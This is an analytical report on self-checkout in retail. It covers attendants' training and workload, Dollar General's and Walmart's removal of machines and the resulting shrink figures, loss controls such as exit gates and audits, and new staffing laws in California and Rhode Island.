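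More accurate machines could make some of these encounters worse. As Moradi and colleagues point out, an attendant can blame a false alarm only because everybody knows the machines make mistakes. If customers came to trust the alerts, the attendant would lose that excuse, and customers would have more reason to hear an alert as an accusation. But better machines should also stop fewer honest customers, so the total number of arguments might still fall.

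Attendants seldom have the authority to do much more than this. Shops generally told the interviewed cashiers not to confront suspected thieves, partly because a thief might be armed. Most of the cashiers had little training in preventing theft and learned on the job.

### Harder baskets at the staffed tills

Self-checkout also changed the work of cashiers who worked only at staffed tills. Customers with a few simple items tended to use the machines, which left the cashiers with larger and more complicated orders. A worker at a big-box store in Georgia told Moradi and colleagues that these orders were so large that ringing them up and bagging them was much more tiring than watching people bag their own.

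The cashiers were often under more pressure as well. One said managers timed her at the till while customers in line grew impatient. Another had to scan and bag large orders alone and didn't see how he could do it quickly enough. Some cashiers preferred working at self-checkout for these reasons, despite the arguments with customers.

If customers with easy baskets move to self-checkout, the average transaction at a staffed till will take longer even when the cashier works just as fast. This makes it harder to compare a cashier's performance before and after a shop installs the machines. A manager who didn't allow for this could mistake the harder work for a drop in productivity.

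### Less training for the job

In a 2011 ECR survey, 66% of attendants said they had received at least a day of training. In a 2022 survey, 60% of those with any training had received half a day or less, and about a third had received only an hour or so. Among all attendants, 26% had no training or weren't sure whether they had any. The drop is large, though the two surveys may have covered different retailers.

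The training also left out much of what attendants had to deal with. Of the attendants who had received training, 36% said it didn't cover loss prevention. Only 58% had learned about walkaways, and 47% about problems with contactless payment. Many attendants wanted to know what to do when a machine froze or jammed. Others wanted to practise what to say to a customer who hadn't scanned something.

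Inexperience doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, since some 87% of the attendants had been with their employer for at least a year and 67% had worked at self-checkout for more than a year. Retailers had noticed a problem before the survey. According to ECR Retail Loss' *SCO Hosts*, an announcement for a meeting about attendants, members of its working group broadly agreed that the role was undervalued and undertrained, and its pressures poorly understood. Many attendants in the survey suggested that managers or head-office staff work a shift at the machines to see for themselves.

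Attendants with more training were more likely to say they could monitor all the customers. Of those with some training, 42% said they could, compared with 24% of those with none. The figure was 53% for those with a day or more of training and 35% for those with about an hour.

Beck concluded that training makes a difference. This is likely, but his figures may overstate how much. Staff who worked at self-checkout only when it was busy were more likely to have had no training, and working only at those times would have made it harder to cope even with good training. Companies that train people for longer may also put more staff on each shift. A retailer could separate these effects by training attendants at some shops first and comparing those shops with similar ones where staffing stayed the same.

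### Did self-checkout leave shops understaffed?

The Shift Project, a research programme that surveys hourly workers in American shops and restaurants, asked 14,778 workers at 135 large companies how often their workplace had too few people to get all the work done. In workplaces with self-checkout, 29% said "always", compared with 23% in those without it. Including those who said "often", the figures were 61% and 52%.

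Workers with self-checkout at their workplace were also 14% more likely to say that customers rarely or never treated them with respect, and 12% more likely to say that customers often or always bullied them. These are relative increases, so the absolute differences are smaller. The Shift Project's other figures suggest that about 15% of workers felt customers rarely or never respected them, and a 14% increase on that is about two percentage points.

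The Shift Project attributes the extra incivility to understaffing, which seems to explain less than half of the difference. In workplaces that were always understaffed, 26% of workers rarely or never felt respected, against 12% elsewhere. Where stores had self-checkout, six more workers in every hundred reported constant understaffing. If understaffing made each of them 14 percentage points more likely to feel disrespected, the overall rise would be 0.84 points, but the actual rise was two points. This estimate is rough because the comparisons used different groups of workers. False alarms and arguments over unscanned goods could account for some of the rest.

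It isn't clear that self-checkout caused the understaffing either. The researchers adjusted for workers' age, education, wages, schedules and union coverage, among other things, but they don't list employer or type of business, and both could matter a great deal. At Trader Joe's, 3% of workers said they were always understaffed, compared with 45% at Target and 47% at CVS. If chains that already ran with few staff were also more likely to adopt self-checkout, the six-point gap could appear even if the machines had no effect on staffing.

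Shops may also have installed the machines because they were short of workers. At the health-food shop in Moradi and colleagues' interviews, the company cut the budget for checkout staff after introducing self-checkout, but nobody lost hours because the shop had never found enough people to use the old budget. A cashier at a petrol-station shop said the machines gave her more time to make drinks and stock shelves. At the shop on the military base, however, a machine replaced the third employee. Self-checkout therefore replaces staff in some shops and not in others, but interviews with 22 people can't show which is more common. All but two of them were still working as cashiers, so the interviews mostly missed people who had lost their jobs or left because of the stress.

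The Shift Project's report concluded that self-checkout "often leads to understaffed workplaces", which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The project's later summary, *Impacts of Self-checkout Machines in the Workplace* (2024), describes only an association. It also notes that the findings played a part in the debate over a bill to regulate staffing at self-checkout. A better test would compare staff hours and customer numbers before and after shops installed self-checkout, and compare those changes with changes at similar shops without it. Retailers should be able to find the hours in their payroll records.

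## Which retailers pulled back, and did their losses fall?

Few of the chains that cut back on self-checkout gave it up altogether. Booths, a grocer in the north of England, came close in November 2023, when it ended the service in most of its shops. Target kept its machines but limited customers to ten items (Morris, 2024, *Dollar General yanks self-checkout in almost 10,000 stores*). Costco also kept its machines and put more staff beside them (CBS News, *Walmart joins other big retailers in scaling back on self-checkout*).

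| Company | What it changed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Booths | Ended most self-checkout in November 2023 | Better experience for customers |
| Costco | Added staff at the machines in November 2023 | Non-members were using other people's cards |
| Target | Set a ten-item limit in most shops in March 2024 | Speed; self-checkout was "twice as fast" in trial shops |
| Dollar General | Removed self-checkout from about 12,000 shops in 2024 | More contact with customers, and lower shrink |
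| Five Below | Removed or limited self-checkout by 2024 | Theft |
| Walmart | Removed self-checkout from individual shops between 2023 and 2026 | Feedback from staff and customers, and local shopping habits |

Walmart has removed self-checkout from individual shops. It took the machines out of three shops in New Mexico in autumn 2023, then out of shops in Shrewsbury, Missouri, and in Cleveland in spring 2024. A spokesperson told Grocery Dive's sister publication at the time that the company had no more conversions to announce. In March 2026 Walmart removed the machines from a shop in South Philadelphia, but not from its four other shops in the city, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Walmart’s rollback of self-checkout continues. This time in South Philadelphia*.

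### 300, 9,000 or 12,000 shops?

Dollar General, a discount chain with about 21,000 small shops, mostly in rural America, made by far the largest retreat from self-checkout. Reports put the number of shops affected at 300, 9,000 or 12,000, depending on which stage of the retreat they describe.

Dollar General was still expanding self-checkout in 2022, when it reached more than 11,000 shops (Estrada, 2025, *Dollar General CFO says shoplifting problem is ‘well in our control’*). Todd Vasos returned as chief executive in October 2023. The following March, he announced that the 300 shops with the most shoplifting would lose all their machines. Another 9,000 would convert some or all of their machines to staffed tills, and any remaining machines would take five items at most. Headlines about almost 10,000 shops losing self-checkout were premature, because some of the 9,000 might have kept some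 machines.

In May 2024 Vasos said the company had removed self-checkout from 3,000 more stores, bringing the total to 12,000. These figures add up only if the 9,000 includes the 300 or the total is rounded, but the difference is too small to matter.

Some shops probably still have the machines. Vasos said in December 2025 that about 6,500 had never had self-checkout, so roughly 14,500 must have had it at some point. Subtracting the 12,000 leaves about 2,500, a rough figure because the chain opens hundreds of shops a year.

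### Service or theft?

Most of these companies cited customer service. Walmart told CBS News that staffed lanes in Shrewsbury would let employees give "more personalized and efficient service", and did not mention theft. Neil Saunders, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, told CBS News that theft was the main reason retailers were removing or restricting self-checkout machines.

A retailer has good reason to prefer the first explanation, since the second accuses its customers. But poor service is a real problem too. Yanliu Huang, a marketing professor at Drexel University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many customers feel entitled to service and are less satisfied when they have to do the work. Huang co-wrote a 2024 study that found self-checkout can hurt customer loyalty.

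Theft clearly mattered at Dollar General. Vasos gave both reasons in March 2024, but the company chose the shops by using AI software to analyse hundreds of thousands of self-checkout purchases and find where theft and mis-scanned items were most common.

Walmart's motives are less clear. In South Philadelphia it kept a few self-checkout machines only for the contractors who deliver its online orders. Concern about theft could explain this, because those drivers would presumably lose that work if they stole. But Walmart may also have kept the machines because drivers don't want personal service. Target's ten-item limit is just as ambiguous, because smaller baskets move through checkout faster and also make it harder to hide an unscanned item.

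### What happened to Dollar General's shrink

Dollar General has told investors how much its shrink changed in several quarters since the removal, which makes it the best large case to test. The figures below cover the whole chain, including shops that never had self-checkout.

| Quarter | Fall in shrink from the same quarter a year earlier |
|---|---|
| August to October 2024 | 29 basis points |
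| November 2024 to January 2025 | 68 basis points |
| February to April 2025 | 61 basis points |
| May to July 2025 | 108 basis points |
| August to October 2025 | 90 basis points |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 62 basis points |

Accounts of the last quarter conflict, probably because the company gave two figures on the same call. AlphaStreet's *Dollar General Corporation Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records 62 basis points for the quarter and 80 for the full financial year. The two figures are consistent, since the last four rows of the table average 80 basis points.

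The two winter rows can be added together because the second starts where the first ends. Shrink fell by 68 basis points in the first winter and by another 62 in the second, leaving it 1.3 percentage points of sales lower than two years before. On sales of $10.9 billion in the quarter, that is about $140 million. Adding up the whole column would be wrong, because each row compares a different pair of quarters.

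Retailers typically lose 1.4% to 1.6% of revenue to shrink, according to Estrada. Dollar General cut its losses by 1.3 points, so it probably started well above that level. If its losses fell to 1.4%, they started at about 2.7%. Because its losses were unusually high, other retailers are unlikely to save as much by removing their machines.

The timing fits the removal reasonably well. Kelly Dilts, then the finance chief, said in December 2024 that any action takes a full year to show up in the accounts, because the company counts stock in its shops through the year. The company had removed most of the machines by May 2024, and the largest fall in losses came in the quarter from May to July 2025, when the full effect should have appeared. However, Retail Dive noted that Dilts didn't say which actions had caused the first improvement.

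Shrink has continued to fall since then. AllMind's *DG Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports a further fall between May and July 2026 but gives no figure. For the newest quarter, EconoTimes' *Dollar General Raises Fiscal 2026 EPS Outlook After Third-Quarter Sales Rise 4.5%* (2026) mentions only that efforts to reduce shrink and damage had offset part of the company's higher fuel costs. If each shop counts its stock about once a year, the counts from summer 2025 already covered a year almost entirely without the machines, so removing them can't explain much of the later fall.

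The size of the fall, 130 basis points over two years, is also hard to explain by self-checkout alone. The chain removed the machines from about 57% of its shops. Suppose, generously, that customers there had scanned every item themselves and that all the shops were equally big. Beck's rule of one basis point of loss for every 1% of sales through self-checkout would then imply a saving of 57 basis points across the chain. Everseen's figure, a loss of 0.46% of self-checkout sales, would imply a saving of 26.

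Losses at Dollar General's machines may have been far above average, especially if nobody watched them for much of the day. Extra cashiers may also deter thieves who never go near a till, an effect neither estimate includes. If neither is true, more than half of the improvement must have come from something else.

### The shops that never had the machines

Vasos gave the best evidence that removing self-checkout was not the only reason shrink fell. In AlphaStreet's *Dollar General Corporation (DG) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he calls the removal "a nice contributor" but adds that shrink had also fallen very substantially in the about 6,500 shops that never had self-checkout. He meant this as good news for investors, because it suggested the company could find further savings.

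Those shops, which never had self-checkout, also provide a comparison group. Their shrink must have fallen for reasons other than removing machines. If the same reasons applied in the shops that did remove them, part of the fall there would have happened anyway. One could estimate the effect of removal by subtracting the fall in the shops that never had self-checkout from the fall in the shops that removed it.

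Vasos didn't give either number, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table below uses the chain-wide fall of 90 basis points from autumn 2025 and three possible values for the shops that never had the machines, assuming equal sales at every shop and leaving out the 2,500 or so that may have kept self-checkout.

| Fall in shops that never had self-checkout | Implied fall in shops that lost it | Difference due to removal |
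|---|---|---|
| 30 basis points | 123 basis points | 93 basis points |
| 60 basis points | 106 basis points | 46 basis points |
| 80 basis points | 95 basis points | 15 basis points |

An executive could reasonably call any value in the first column very substantial, so removing self-checkout might account for most of the improvement or very little of it.

Even the real numbers wouldn't fully settle the question, because the two groups of shops probably differed from the start. The company may never have put machines in its smallest or quietest shops, where there was less theft to prevent. It also removed them first where losses were worst, and shops often do better after a terrible year, whatever their managers do. This second problem is probably small, since the company removed the machines from about five in six of the shops that had them.

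Many other things changed at the same time. Dollar General put more employees at its checkouts when it took out the machines, so even a perfect comparison would measure the combined effect of both changes. Staff turnover fell at every level in the shops. In autumn 2025 the average shop held 8.2% less stock than a year earlier, which leaves less to steal and makes the rest easier to track. The company also remodelled 1,175 shops in that quarter alone. In March 2026 Dilts's successor, Donny Lau, told investors that further savings on shrink and damaged goods would come from holding less stock, running shops better and lowering turnover among store managers.

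More spending on staff doesn't seem to explain the latest fall in losses. In the quarter to January 2026, shop wages fell as a share of sales while shrink improved by another 62 basis points. Sales were growing quickly, though, so the shops may have had just as many staff.

Vasos told analysts on 3 December 2026 that Dollar General was happy with what it spends on labour in its shops, according to *Could more store associates solve Dollar General’s FTC woes?* (James, 2026). He wouldn't comment on a lawsuit in which the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, accuses the chain of deceptive pricing. The company was asked whether more employees would help with pricing discrepancies. Bringing back cashiers may not help much with the discrepancies, because somebody still has to change the shelf labels.

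Dollar General could estimate the effect of removing self-checkout on shrink much better from records it already has, which show each shop's shrink at each stock count and when the shop lost its machines. It could start by comparing the shops that lost self-checkout with similar ones that kept a few machines.

### Fewer police calls at one Walmart

The best-known example is the Walmart in Shrewsbury, a suburb of St Louis. Kiosk Marketplace's *Walmart reverses course on self-checkout following spike in theft, police calls* (2025) reports that police responded to 509 calls there between January and May 2024, and 183 in the same months of 2025, after the store removed its self-checkout machines. Arrests fell from 108 to 49, according to Yardbarker, which credited the local Webster-Kirkwood Times. The police chief, Lisa Vargas, called it "a huge change" and thanked Walmart for taking the machines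 out.

Calls fell by 64% and arrests by 55%. Chance alone wouldn't produce drops that large, so something about the shop, its customers or its dealings with the police must have changed.

The comparison probably understates the fall, because about five of the 22 weeks in the "before" period came after the machines had gone. Gray News' *A Walmart location is replacing self-checkout lanes with staffed checkout aisles* (2024) reported on 16 April 2024 that removal had begun the previous weekend and would take around two weeks. If calls had already dropped to their 2025 rate in those five weeks, the shop generated about four calls a day with self-checkout and 1.2 without it, a fall of 70%. Monthly figures for 2024 would be more useful than either percentage, because they would show whether calls dropped in May or had started falling before the removal.

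More seriously, nobody has published figures for a comparison shop. If shoplifting fell across St Louis in 2025, or if Walmart hired a guard at the Shrewsbury entrance, calls would have dropped even with the machines still in place. Thieves may also have moved to neighbouring shops. Shrewsbury Police Department's *Police Crime Report 04/01/24 To 04/07/24* (2024) recorded 27 shoplifting incidents in the Watson Road business district, where the Walmart stands, in one week just before the removal. Comparing that count with spring 2025 figures for the same district, excluding Walmart, would help show whether theft fell everywhere or moved to nearby shops.

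The number of calls also depends on how often employees notice a theft and decide to report it. An employee who spends all day watching customers scan their own shopping may call the police more often than a cashier who is busy with a queue. Walmart could also have told staff to stop calling about small thefts. Police made 21 arrests for every 100 calls in 2024 and 27 in 2025, so the calls that disappeared were less likely than the rest to have led to an arrest. That slightly supports the idea that staff stopped reporting minor cases. But self-checkout may also have caused many minor incidents, such as disputes over an unscanned item, that really did stop.

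Some coverage also got the order of events wrong. Kiosk Marketplace wrote in June 2025 that Walmart's decision came after police data showed a dramatic fall. Walmart had removed the machines 14 months earlier, and the fall came afterward, so the police figures can't have been the reason.

Removing self-checkout probably reduced theft in Shrewsbury, since the drop was large and followed soon after. Walmart has published neither the shop's shrink nor the extra wages it paid, so we don't know how much money it saved. The police saved time, because they had 326 fewer calls to answer in five months, or about two a day. No retailer's accounts would have counted that police time as a cost of self-checkout.

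### Was it a retreat?

TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout* (October 2026) reported a survey of 340 retailers in which 36% planned to invest in self-checkout, down seven percentage points from a year earlier. Self-checkout was the only technology in the survey in which interest fell. A fall in planned spending doesn't mean that any retailer is removing machines, because one that already has enough has no need to buy more. Toast, which ran the survey, sells till systems, and its respondents may not resemble the big chains.

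Self-checkout use has held up much better than the headlines imply. It still handled more than half of transactions in the 2026 ECR study. In American grocery shops, the share reported by FMI nearly doubled between 2018 and 2021, to 30%, and has since risen slightly to about a third. The surveys may not have covered the same companies, but they show no sign of a decline. Growth seems to have slowed sharply after 2021, as one would expect if the pandemic had brought forward several years of it.

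The reversal looks bigger when measured by number of shops than by sales. Dollar General's 12,000 shops each sell only about $2 million a year, roughly a tenth of the sales of the example supermarket used earlier to estimate losses. Walmart's removals up to spring 2026 include only a handful of named shops, out of thousands in the United States. Most of Target's shops still have their machines, but now reserve them for small baskets, which customers were already more likely to take there.

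Saunders told CBS News in 2024 that retailers were "pulling back, but not abandoning" self-checkout, and that still seems about right. He expected an end to the "free-for-all" in which anyone could use the machines for anything. Huang also expects self-checkout to survive, because people with only a few items like to avoid waiting behind full trolleys.

Dollar General did retreat from self-checkout, removing machines from most of the shops that had them only two years after a major expansion. But "retreat" is too strong a word for the industry as a whole, because many more retailers kept self-checkout and had to find other ways to limit their losses from it.

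## Which controls recovered some of the lost oversight?

Retailers that kept self-checkout have tried to make up for the missing cashier with on-screen prompts, cameras, gates, spot checks and extra attendants. The University of Leicester gave results for four of these controls when it announced ECR Retail Loss's 2026 study.

| Control | What it does | Reported result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
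| On-screen prompt | Asks the customer to check or rescan an item | Customers correct themselves more than 80% of the time | Anything that doesn't trigger a prompt |
| Missed-scan detection | Looks for goods that pass the scanner without registering | 9% lower losses | Most walkaways |
| Personal display screen | Shows customers footage of themselves scanning | 12% lower losses | Customers who don't mind being on camera |
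| Exit gate | Blocks the way out, in newer versions until the customer pays | 28% fewer walkaways at one retailer | Unscanned goods in a partly paid basket |

These percentages can't be used to rank the controls, because they measure different things. The first is the share of prompts that customers act on, the gate figure covers only walkaways, and the other two cover losses more generally.

### Why prompts work better on mistakes than on theft

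A customer who thinks a tin has scanned is willing to pay for it and only needs to know that it hasn't. A prompt appears within seconds, while the tin is still within reach and before an employee has to point out the missed scan.

A thief already knows that the item hasn't scanned. When the prompt appears, the thief can scan the item, pass the missed scan off as a mistake and try again with another item, or switch to a method that triggers no prompt. According to Convenience Store, some retailers expect more customers to swap barcodes, stack products so that one hides another, or find new ways to make a payment fail.

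Prompts may still deter some thieves. The 2018 study by ECR Retail Loss cites research on how would-be offenders weigh the risk of getting caught, the effort, the reward and the likely punishment. A prompt makes getting caught seem more likely, which probably matters most to someone acting on impulse. It adds little threat of punishment, since a thief who then scans the item faces none.

Missed-scan detection cuts losses by only 9%, even though customers respond to more than 80% of prompts. This may be because the cameras detect only a small part of what goes missing. If the 9% refers to self-checkout losses, and customers correct 80% of what the cameras detect, the cameras are detecting only about 11% of the losses by value.

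The university didn't specify whether the 9% is a share of self-checkout losses or of all a shop's losses. The example supermarket, with €20 million in annual sales, loses about €46,000 a year at self-checkout and about €280,000 overall, so missed-scan detection would save it either €4,000 or €25,000 a year. The smaller saving seems more plausible, because the larger one would be more than half of the shop's self-checkout losses.

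The 12% figure for personal screens is useful because in 2018 retailers disagreed about whether the screens did anything, and there was no evidence either way. But losses were also falling for other reasons. Everseen notes that executives at Kroger, Target, Dollar General and the discount-clothing group TJX told investors in early 2026 that lower shrink was raising profits. It adds that nobody knows how much of the fall came from particular security measures. Without a comparison group, a retailer that installed screens during those years could easily credit them with a fall that would have happened anyway.

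### What an exit gate can and can't stop

A gate connected to the till stays shut if a card payment fails, so an honest customer can go back and pay. In ECR Retail Loss's 2025 survey of 18 retailers, many had already added gates, and retailers were planning versions that open only after payment. These check that a payment has gone through but not what is in the bag, so someone who pays for a packet of chewing gum can still walk out with an unscanned steak.

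One retailer's losses seem to have fallen too much for the gates to have stopped only walkaways. Besides the 28% drop in walkaways, The Grocer reported that store losses fell by 30 to 40 basis points over 12 months. At the example supermarket, that would be €60,000 to €80,000 a year, more than its total self-checkout losses. Cutting walkaways by 28% would save it only about €2,600 to €3,900 a year if they make up 20% to 30% of self-checkout losses, as some retailers estimated.

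The gates may also have stopped thieves who never used a till, such as someone pushing a full trolley out through the checkout area. The retailer may have had much higher losses than the example shop, or changed something else at the same time. If it put gates in the shops with the highest losses first, losses there might have fallen anyway.

Some cheaper measures also target customers who leave without realizing they haven't paid. Several of the 18 retailers had added louder sounds or a clear message that the customer hasn't paid yet. Some attendants ask customers whether they would like a receipt, which reminds them to pay without accusing them. The survey didn't measure how well these measures worked.

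### Why checking a few items finds so few errors

Customers who scan with handheld devices sometimes have to let an employee recheck their shopping before they pay. In a partial audit the employee rechecks some of the items, and in a full audit all of them. ECR Retail Loss's 2018 study found at least one error in 2.88% of about 17 million partial audits, but in 43.4% of nearly 20,000 full audits.

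Much of this gap comes from the arithmetic of sampling. Suppose a basket holds 30 items, one of them unscanned, and an employee picks five at random. The chance of picking the unscanned item is five in 30, or one in six. If 43.4% of baskets contained one such item, partial audits would find it in about 7.2% of cases:

43.4% × 5 ÷ 30 = 7.2%

Full audits found errors 15 times as often as partial audits. Sampling explains a factor of six, which leaves a factor of 2.5, so partial audits found errors less than half as often as expected from sampling alone.

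More realistic assumptions make the unexplained part larger. Some baskets must have contained several errors, and if two of the 30 items were unscanned, five random picks would include at least one of them 31% of the time. The average basket was probably also smaller than 30 items. The five retailers that supplied the partial audits took just over €6 billion from 140 million shopping trips, or about €43 a trip. At €2.50 an item, that is roughly 17 items, and five picks would include a single unscanned one 29% of the time.

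One possible explanation is that employees checked fewer than five items. Checking two out of 30 would give a rate of 2.9%, almost exactly what the retailers found. Employees may also have picked whatever was on top, or hurried because other customers were waiting. Full audits reveal when a customer has scanned something twice, but partial audits rarely do. The full audits also all came from one grocer, whose customers may have made more mistakes than other retailers' customers.

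The way retailers chose customers for partial audits should have narrowed the gap. Full audits were random, but many retailers used software to pick customers for partial audits, based on signs such as earlier errors or items removed from the bill. If the software worked, those customers should have had more errors than average.

A manager who took the 2.88% at face value would think that 97% of customers had scanned everything correctly. But fully auditing every basket would take about as long as having a cashier scan it, so the shop would lose most of its labour savings.

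The grocer that supplied the full audits solved this by rechecking only one customer in 5,000, chosen at random. Twenty thousand random audits are enough to estimate its error rate to within about 0.7 percentage points, and even 1,000 would estimate it to within about three. Full audits of a small random sample can therefore measure the problem, which also matters for anyone rechecking an AI agent's work. Partial audits are better suited to reminding customers that they might be checked.

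Retailers have also found ways to make partial audits more effective. Some give employees a list of the scanned items ranked by price. An employee who sees an expensive bottle of whisky in the trolley but not near the top of the list knows at once that the customer hasn't scanned it. Another list shows loose goods with identical weights, which may mean the customer weighed one bag and used its label for several.

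Larger baskets are also more likely to contain errors. Full audits found an error in 25.6% of baskets with fewer than 15 items and in 67.7% of those with 57 or more. These figures support limits like Target's ten items, although they come from handheld scanners. A limit helps only if customers take larger baskets to a cashier instead of splitting them into several small transactions.

### The cost of stopping honest customers

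Most self-checkout transactions contain no missed scan, so even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 2% of transactions contain a missed scan, and that a system catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 transactions it would raise 16 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so about three out of four alerts would be wrong.

Retail TouchPoints' *How Computer Vision is Reducing Shrink and Reshaping Store Operations* reports that weight checks and similar rules produce so many false alerts that shop staff begin to ignore them. The article argues for camera systems, so it has a reason to criticise the alternatives. But one retailer in the 2018 study also worried about attendants who "hide" behind a podium and deal with alerts remotely. An attendant who cancels an alert without looking at the customer hasn't checked anything. The retailer could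 count how often attendants cancelled alerts remotely and look for shops that were above average.

Some retailers preferred higher losses to constant false alarms. A manager at one of the companies that had switched off their weight checks by 2018 expected losses to rise, but said that turning the scales back on would be a failure. Another company switched off its checks only at peak times, when attendants are least able to watch the machines.

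As a less drastic option, one retailer set its scales to ignore the first mismatch in each transaction, and reported much happier customers without a big increase in shrink. That is encouraging, but many retailers at the time measured these losses poorly, and customers who discovered the setting could take one item without paying on every visit. Retailers can also use cameras to check weight alerts before they reach the attendant, so that fewer false alerts get through.

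A false alarm does more harm if an employee treats the customer as a thief. Retailers' guesses of how much of the loss comes from theft range from 6% to 80%. If the same range applied to incidents, an employee who assumed that every missed scan was theft would be wrong 20% to 94% of the time.

This is why retailers in the 2018 study trained attendants to act as though the customer had made a mistake. If someone scans only three of ten yoghurts, the attendant offers to help because the others "don't seem to have scanned properly". The offer helps honest customers, though it also gives thieves an excuse. This approach can still go wrong, as it did when a customer swore at the grocery cashier who asked about two unpaid items. Little public data seems to exist on how many innocent customers shops accuse, so that harm is hard to weigh against a 9% or 12% reduction in losses.

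### Laws that require more staff

Some American lawmakers have set minimum staffing levels for self-checkout. Long Beach, California, was the first city in the country to pass such a law, according to *Long Beach Becomes First City in the Nation* (2025), a press release from UFCW Local 324, a branch of the food workers' union. Since 21 September 2025, grocery shops and drugstores covered by the law have had to assign at least one employee to every three self-checkout machines. California Workplace Law Blog's *City of Long Beach Staffing for Self-Check Out Ordinance Takes Effect* (2025) explains that the employee can't do any other work while supervising them.

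Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, also in California, followed with almost identical laws in 2026 (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026, *From Long Beach to Providence*). Rhode Island passed the first statewide law, which takes effect in January 2027 (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026, *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act*). San Francisco is considering a similar rule proposed by Rafael Mandelman, a member of its Board of Supervisors (Hughes, 2026, *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts*).

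| Place | In force from | Required for every three machines | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Beach | September 2025 | One attendant with no other work | At least one staffed till; 15-item limit; no self-checkout for certain locked or secured goods |
| Costa Mesa | April 2026 | One attendant | At least one staffed till; signs asking for about 15 items; no self-checkout for goods that need identification or have security tags |
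| Rhode Island | January 2027 | One staffed till | No other duties for attendants while they monitor the machines; no ratio before 8 a.m. or after 8 p.m. |
| San Francisco | Proposed October 2026 | One staffed till | Would cover drugstores and larger grocery shops |

Rhode Island's law will require one till where a cashier serves customers for every three self-checkout machines. Payments Dive described it as requiring a worker for every three machines, which blurs the difference between a staffed till and an attendant. A Rhode Island shop with six machines will need two staffed tills, but one attendant could still watch all six machines. In Long Beach, the same shop needs two attendants and one staffed till.

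The Californian laws are based on the assumption that attendants with fewer machines will prevent more losses. Fewer machines should at least give attendants more time to watch each one. In the earlier example, where each machine produces four alerts an hour, an attendant with three machines has about 13 minutes an hour to watch each one, while an attendant with six has less than four. But in Beck's survey, only 47% of attendants with one to four machines said they could monitor them all, so reducing the number of machines per attendant may not be enough.

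The City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* (2026) also reduces the number of alerts by barring customers from using the machines for alcohol, tobacco and goods whose security tags an employee must remove. Age checks and security tags were the two interruptions that attendants in Beck's survey most often said happened many times an hour. A shop that sends those goods to a cashier could free much of the attendant's time without hiring anyone.

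Rhode Island's law relies on customers using staffed tills when more of them are open, which would leave fewer people to watch at self-checkout. It does less to improve oversight of customers who stay at the machines, though it does stop shops from having the self-checkout attendant run a till at the same time.

Theft alone probably can't justify an extra employee at a typical shop. Keeping one more till open from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. every day takes 4,380 hours of work a year. Even if it eliminated the roughly €50,000 that self-checkout costs the example supermarket, the saving would pay only about €11 an hour. The extra employee is easier to justify at a shop with very high losses, and a cashier also serves customers. But for most shops, these laws have to be justified partly by better service and working conditions.

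### What unions and retailers argue

Supporters of the laws also cite safety, customer service and jobs. In Long Beach, they told city officials that shop workers face more theft, threats and violence, and that adequate staffing is the best deterrent, according to the city manager's memo, *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (Modica, 2025). Valarie Lawson, the president of Rhode Island's Senate, said customers have to wait for "an overtaxed employee" when a machine goes wrong, Legal Newsline reported. Megan Cotter, who sponsored the bill in the state House, called it "a jobs issue".

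Retailers object that many customers prefer the machines, and that shops should decide how to use their own staff. Scott Bromberg, who heads a Rhode Island food retailers' group, complained that the law applies to grocery shops but not to hardware or dollar shops. Tracy Anthony of Clements Marketplace, a small Rhode Island grocer, said her shop hadn't cut checkout staff when it added self-checkout, but that employees often call in sick and the law would force it to shut machines when it couldn't find cover.

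Rhode Island lawmakers eased the requirements over time. A 2023 version would have required one staffed till for each machine and allowed no more than eight machines, and a 2025 version would have required one staffed till for every two machines. Nobody seems to have evidence that three machines per staffed till is the right number. Retailers in the 2018 study generally thought one attendant could manage five or six machines, but they paid the attendants' wages and so had a reason to favor fewer attendants.

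Some of the evidence behind the laws is weak. Focal News' *Mandelman Moves to Curb Self-Checkout in San Francisco Stores* (2026) reports that Mandelman cited the vendor Grabango's estimate of losses at 3.5% of sales. That is far above anything the ECR studies found for fixed machines. He also cited a rise of more than 20% in store losses in the first year of self-checkout, which has much better support.

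### Most Long Beach shops closed their machines

Shops in Long Beach first responded to the law by closing or restricting self-checkout. Within days of the law taking effect, four Vons supermarkets had closed their machines, according to KABC's *Self-checkout at some Long Beach stores closed due to new staffing ordinance* (2025). In an August 2026 memo based on a survey of managers and company representatives, the city reported that ten of the 13 shops had closed self-checkout completely and the other three had restricted it (Long Beach Post, 2026).

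The managers said customers faced longer queues, and some chains said they were warier of opening new shops in the city. Several also reported more staff around the checkouts, which the law was meant to achieve. Union representatives said their members had lighter workloads and shops were safer. Both groups have a stake in how the law is judged, and the memo summarised their views without giving the raw answers.

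It isn't clear that the staffing ratio caused the closures. If each machine serves 20 customers an hour, one attendant with three machines handles 60, probably still more than a cashier can serve. The ratio makes self-checkout less profitable, especially at quiet times, but doesn't obviously make it useless. Managers complained most about the complicated rules, such as which secured goods customers could buy and how to count loose fruit towards the 15-item limit.

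The risk of a lawsuit may also have mattered. In Costa Mesa, a customer or employee can sue if a shop doesn't fix a violation within 15 days of written notice. The penalty starts at $100 for each employee of the shop and can reach $1,000 per employee per day, so a shop with 80 employees could eventually owe $80,000 a day. Long Beach also allows lawsuits. Closing the machines is the safest choice for a manager who can't be sure of having enough staff on every shift. Rhode Island gives a warning for a first violation and fines shops at most $500 a day after that. Because these penalties are milder, fewer shops may close their machines there.

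### No theft figures yet test the laws

Long Beach had no figures on self-checkout theft before it passed the law because, according to Modica's memo, police records don't show what kind of checkout a shop uses or how many staff it has. Reported shoplifting rose from 1,705 incidents in 2023 to 2,519 in 2024, but was already falling in early 2025, with 753 incidents compared with 819 in the same months of 2024.

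A change in the number of reported thefts after September 2025 wouldn't show whether the law worked. A further fall could reflect a national trend, since American retailers reported less shoplifting overall in 2025, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NRF Study* (2026). A rise could reflect easier reporting, even if theft stayed the same. In *DirectConnect Retail Theft Pilot Program* (Hebeish and Haubert, 2025), the city's police chief and prosecutor described plans to make it easier for shops to report theft, two days before the law took effect.

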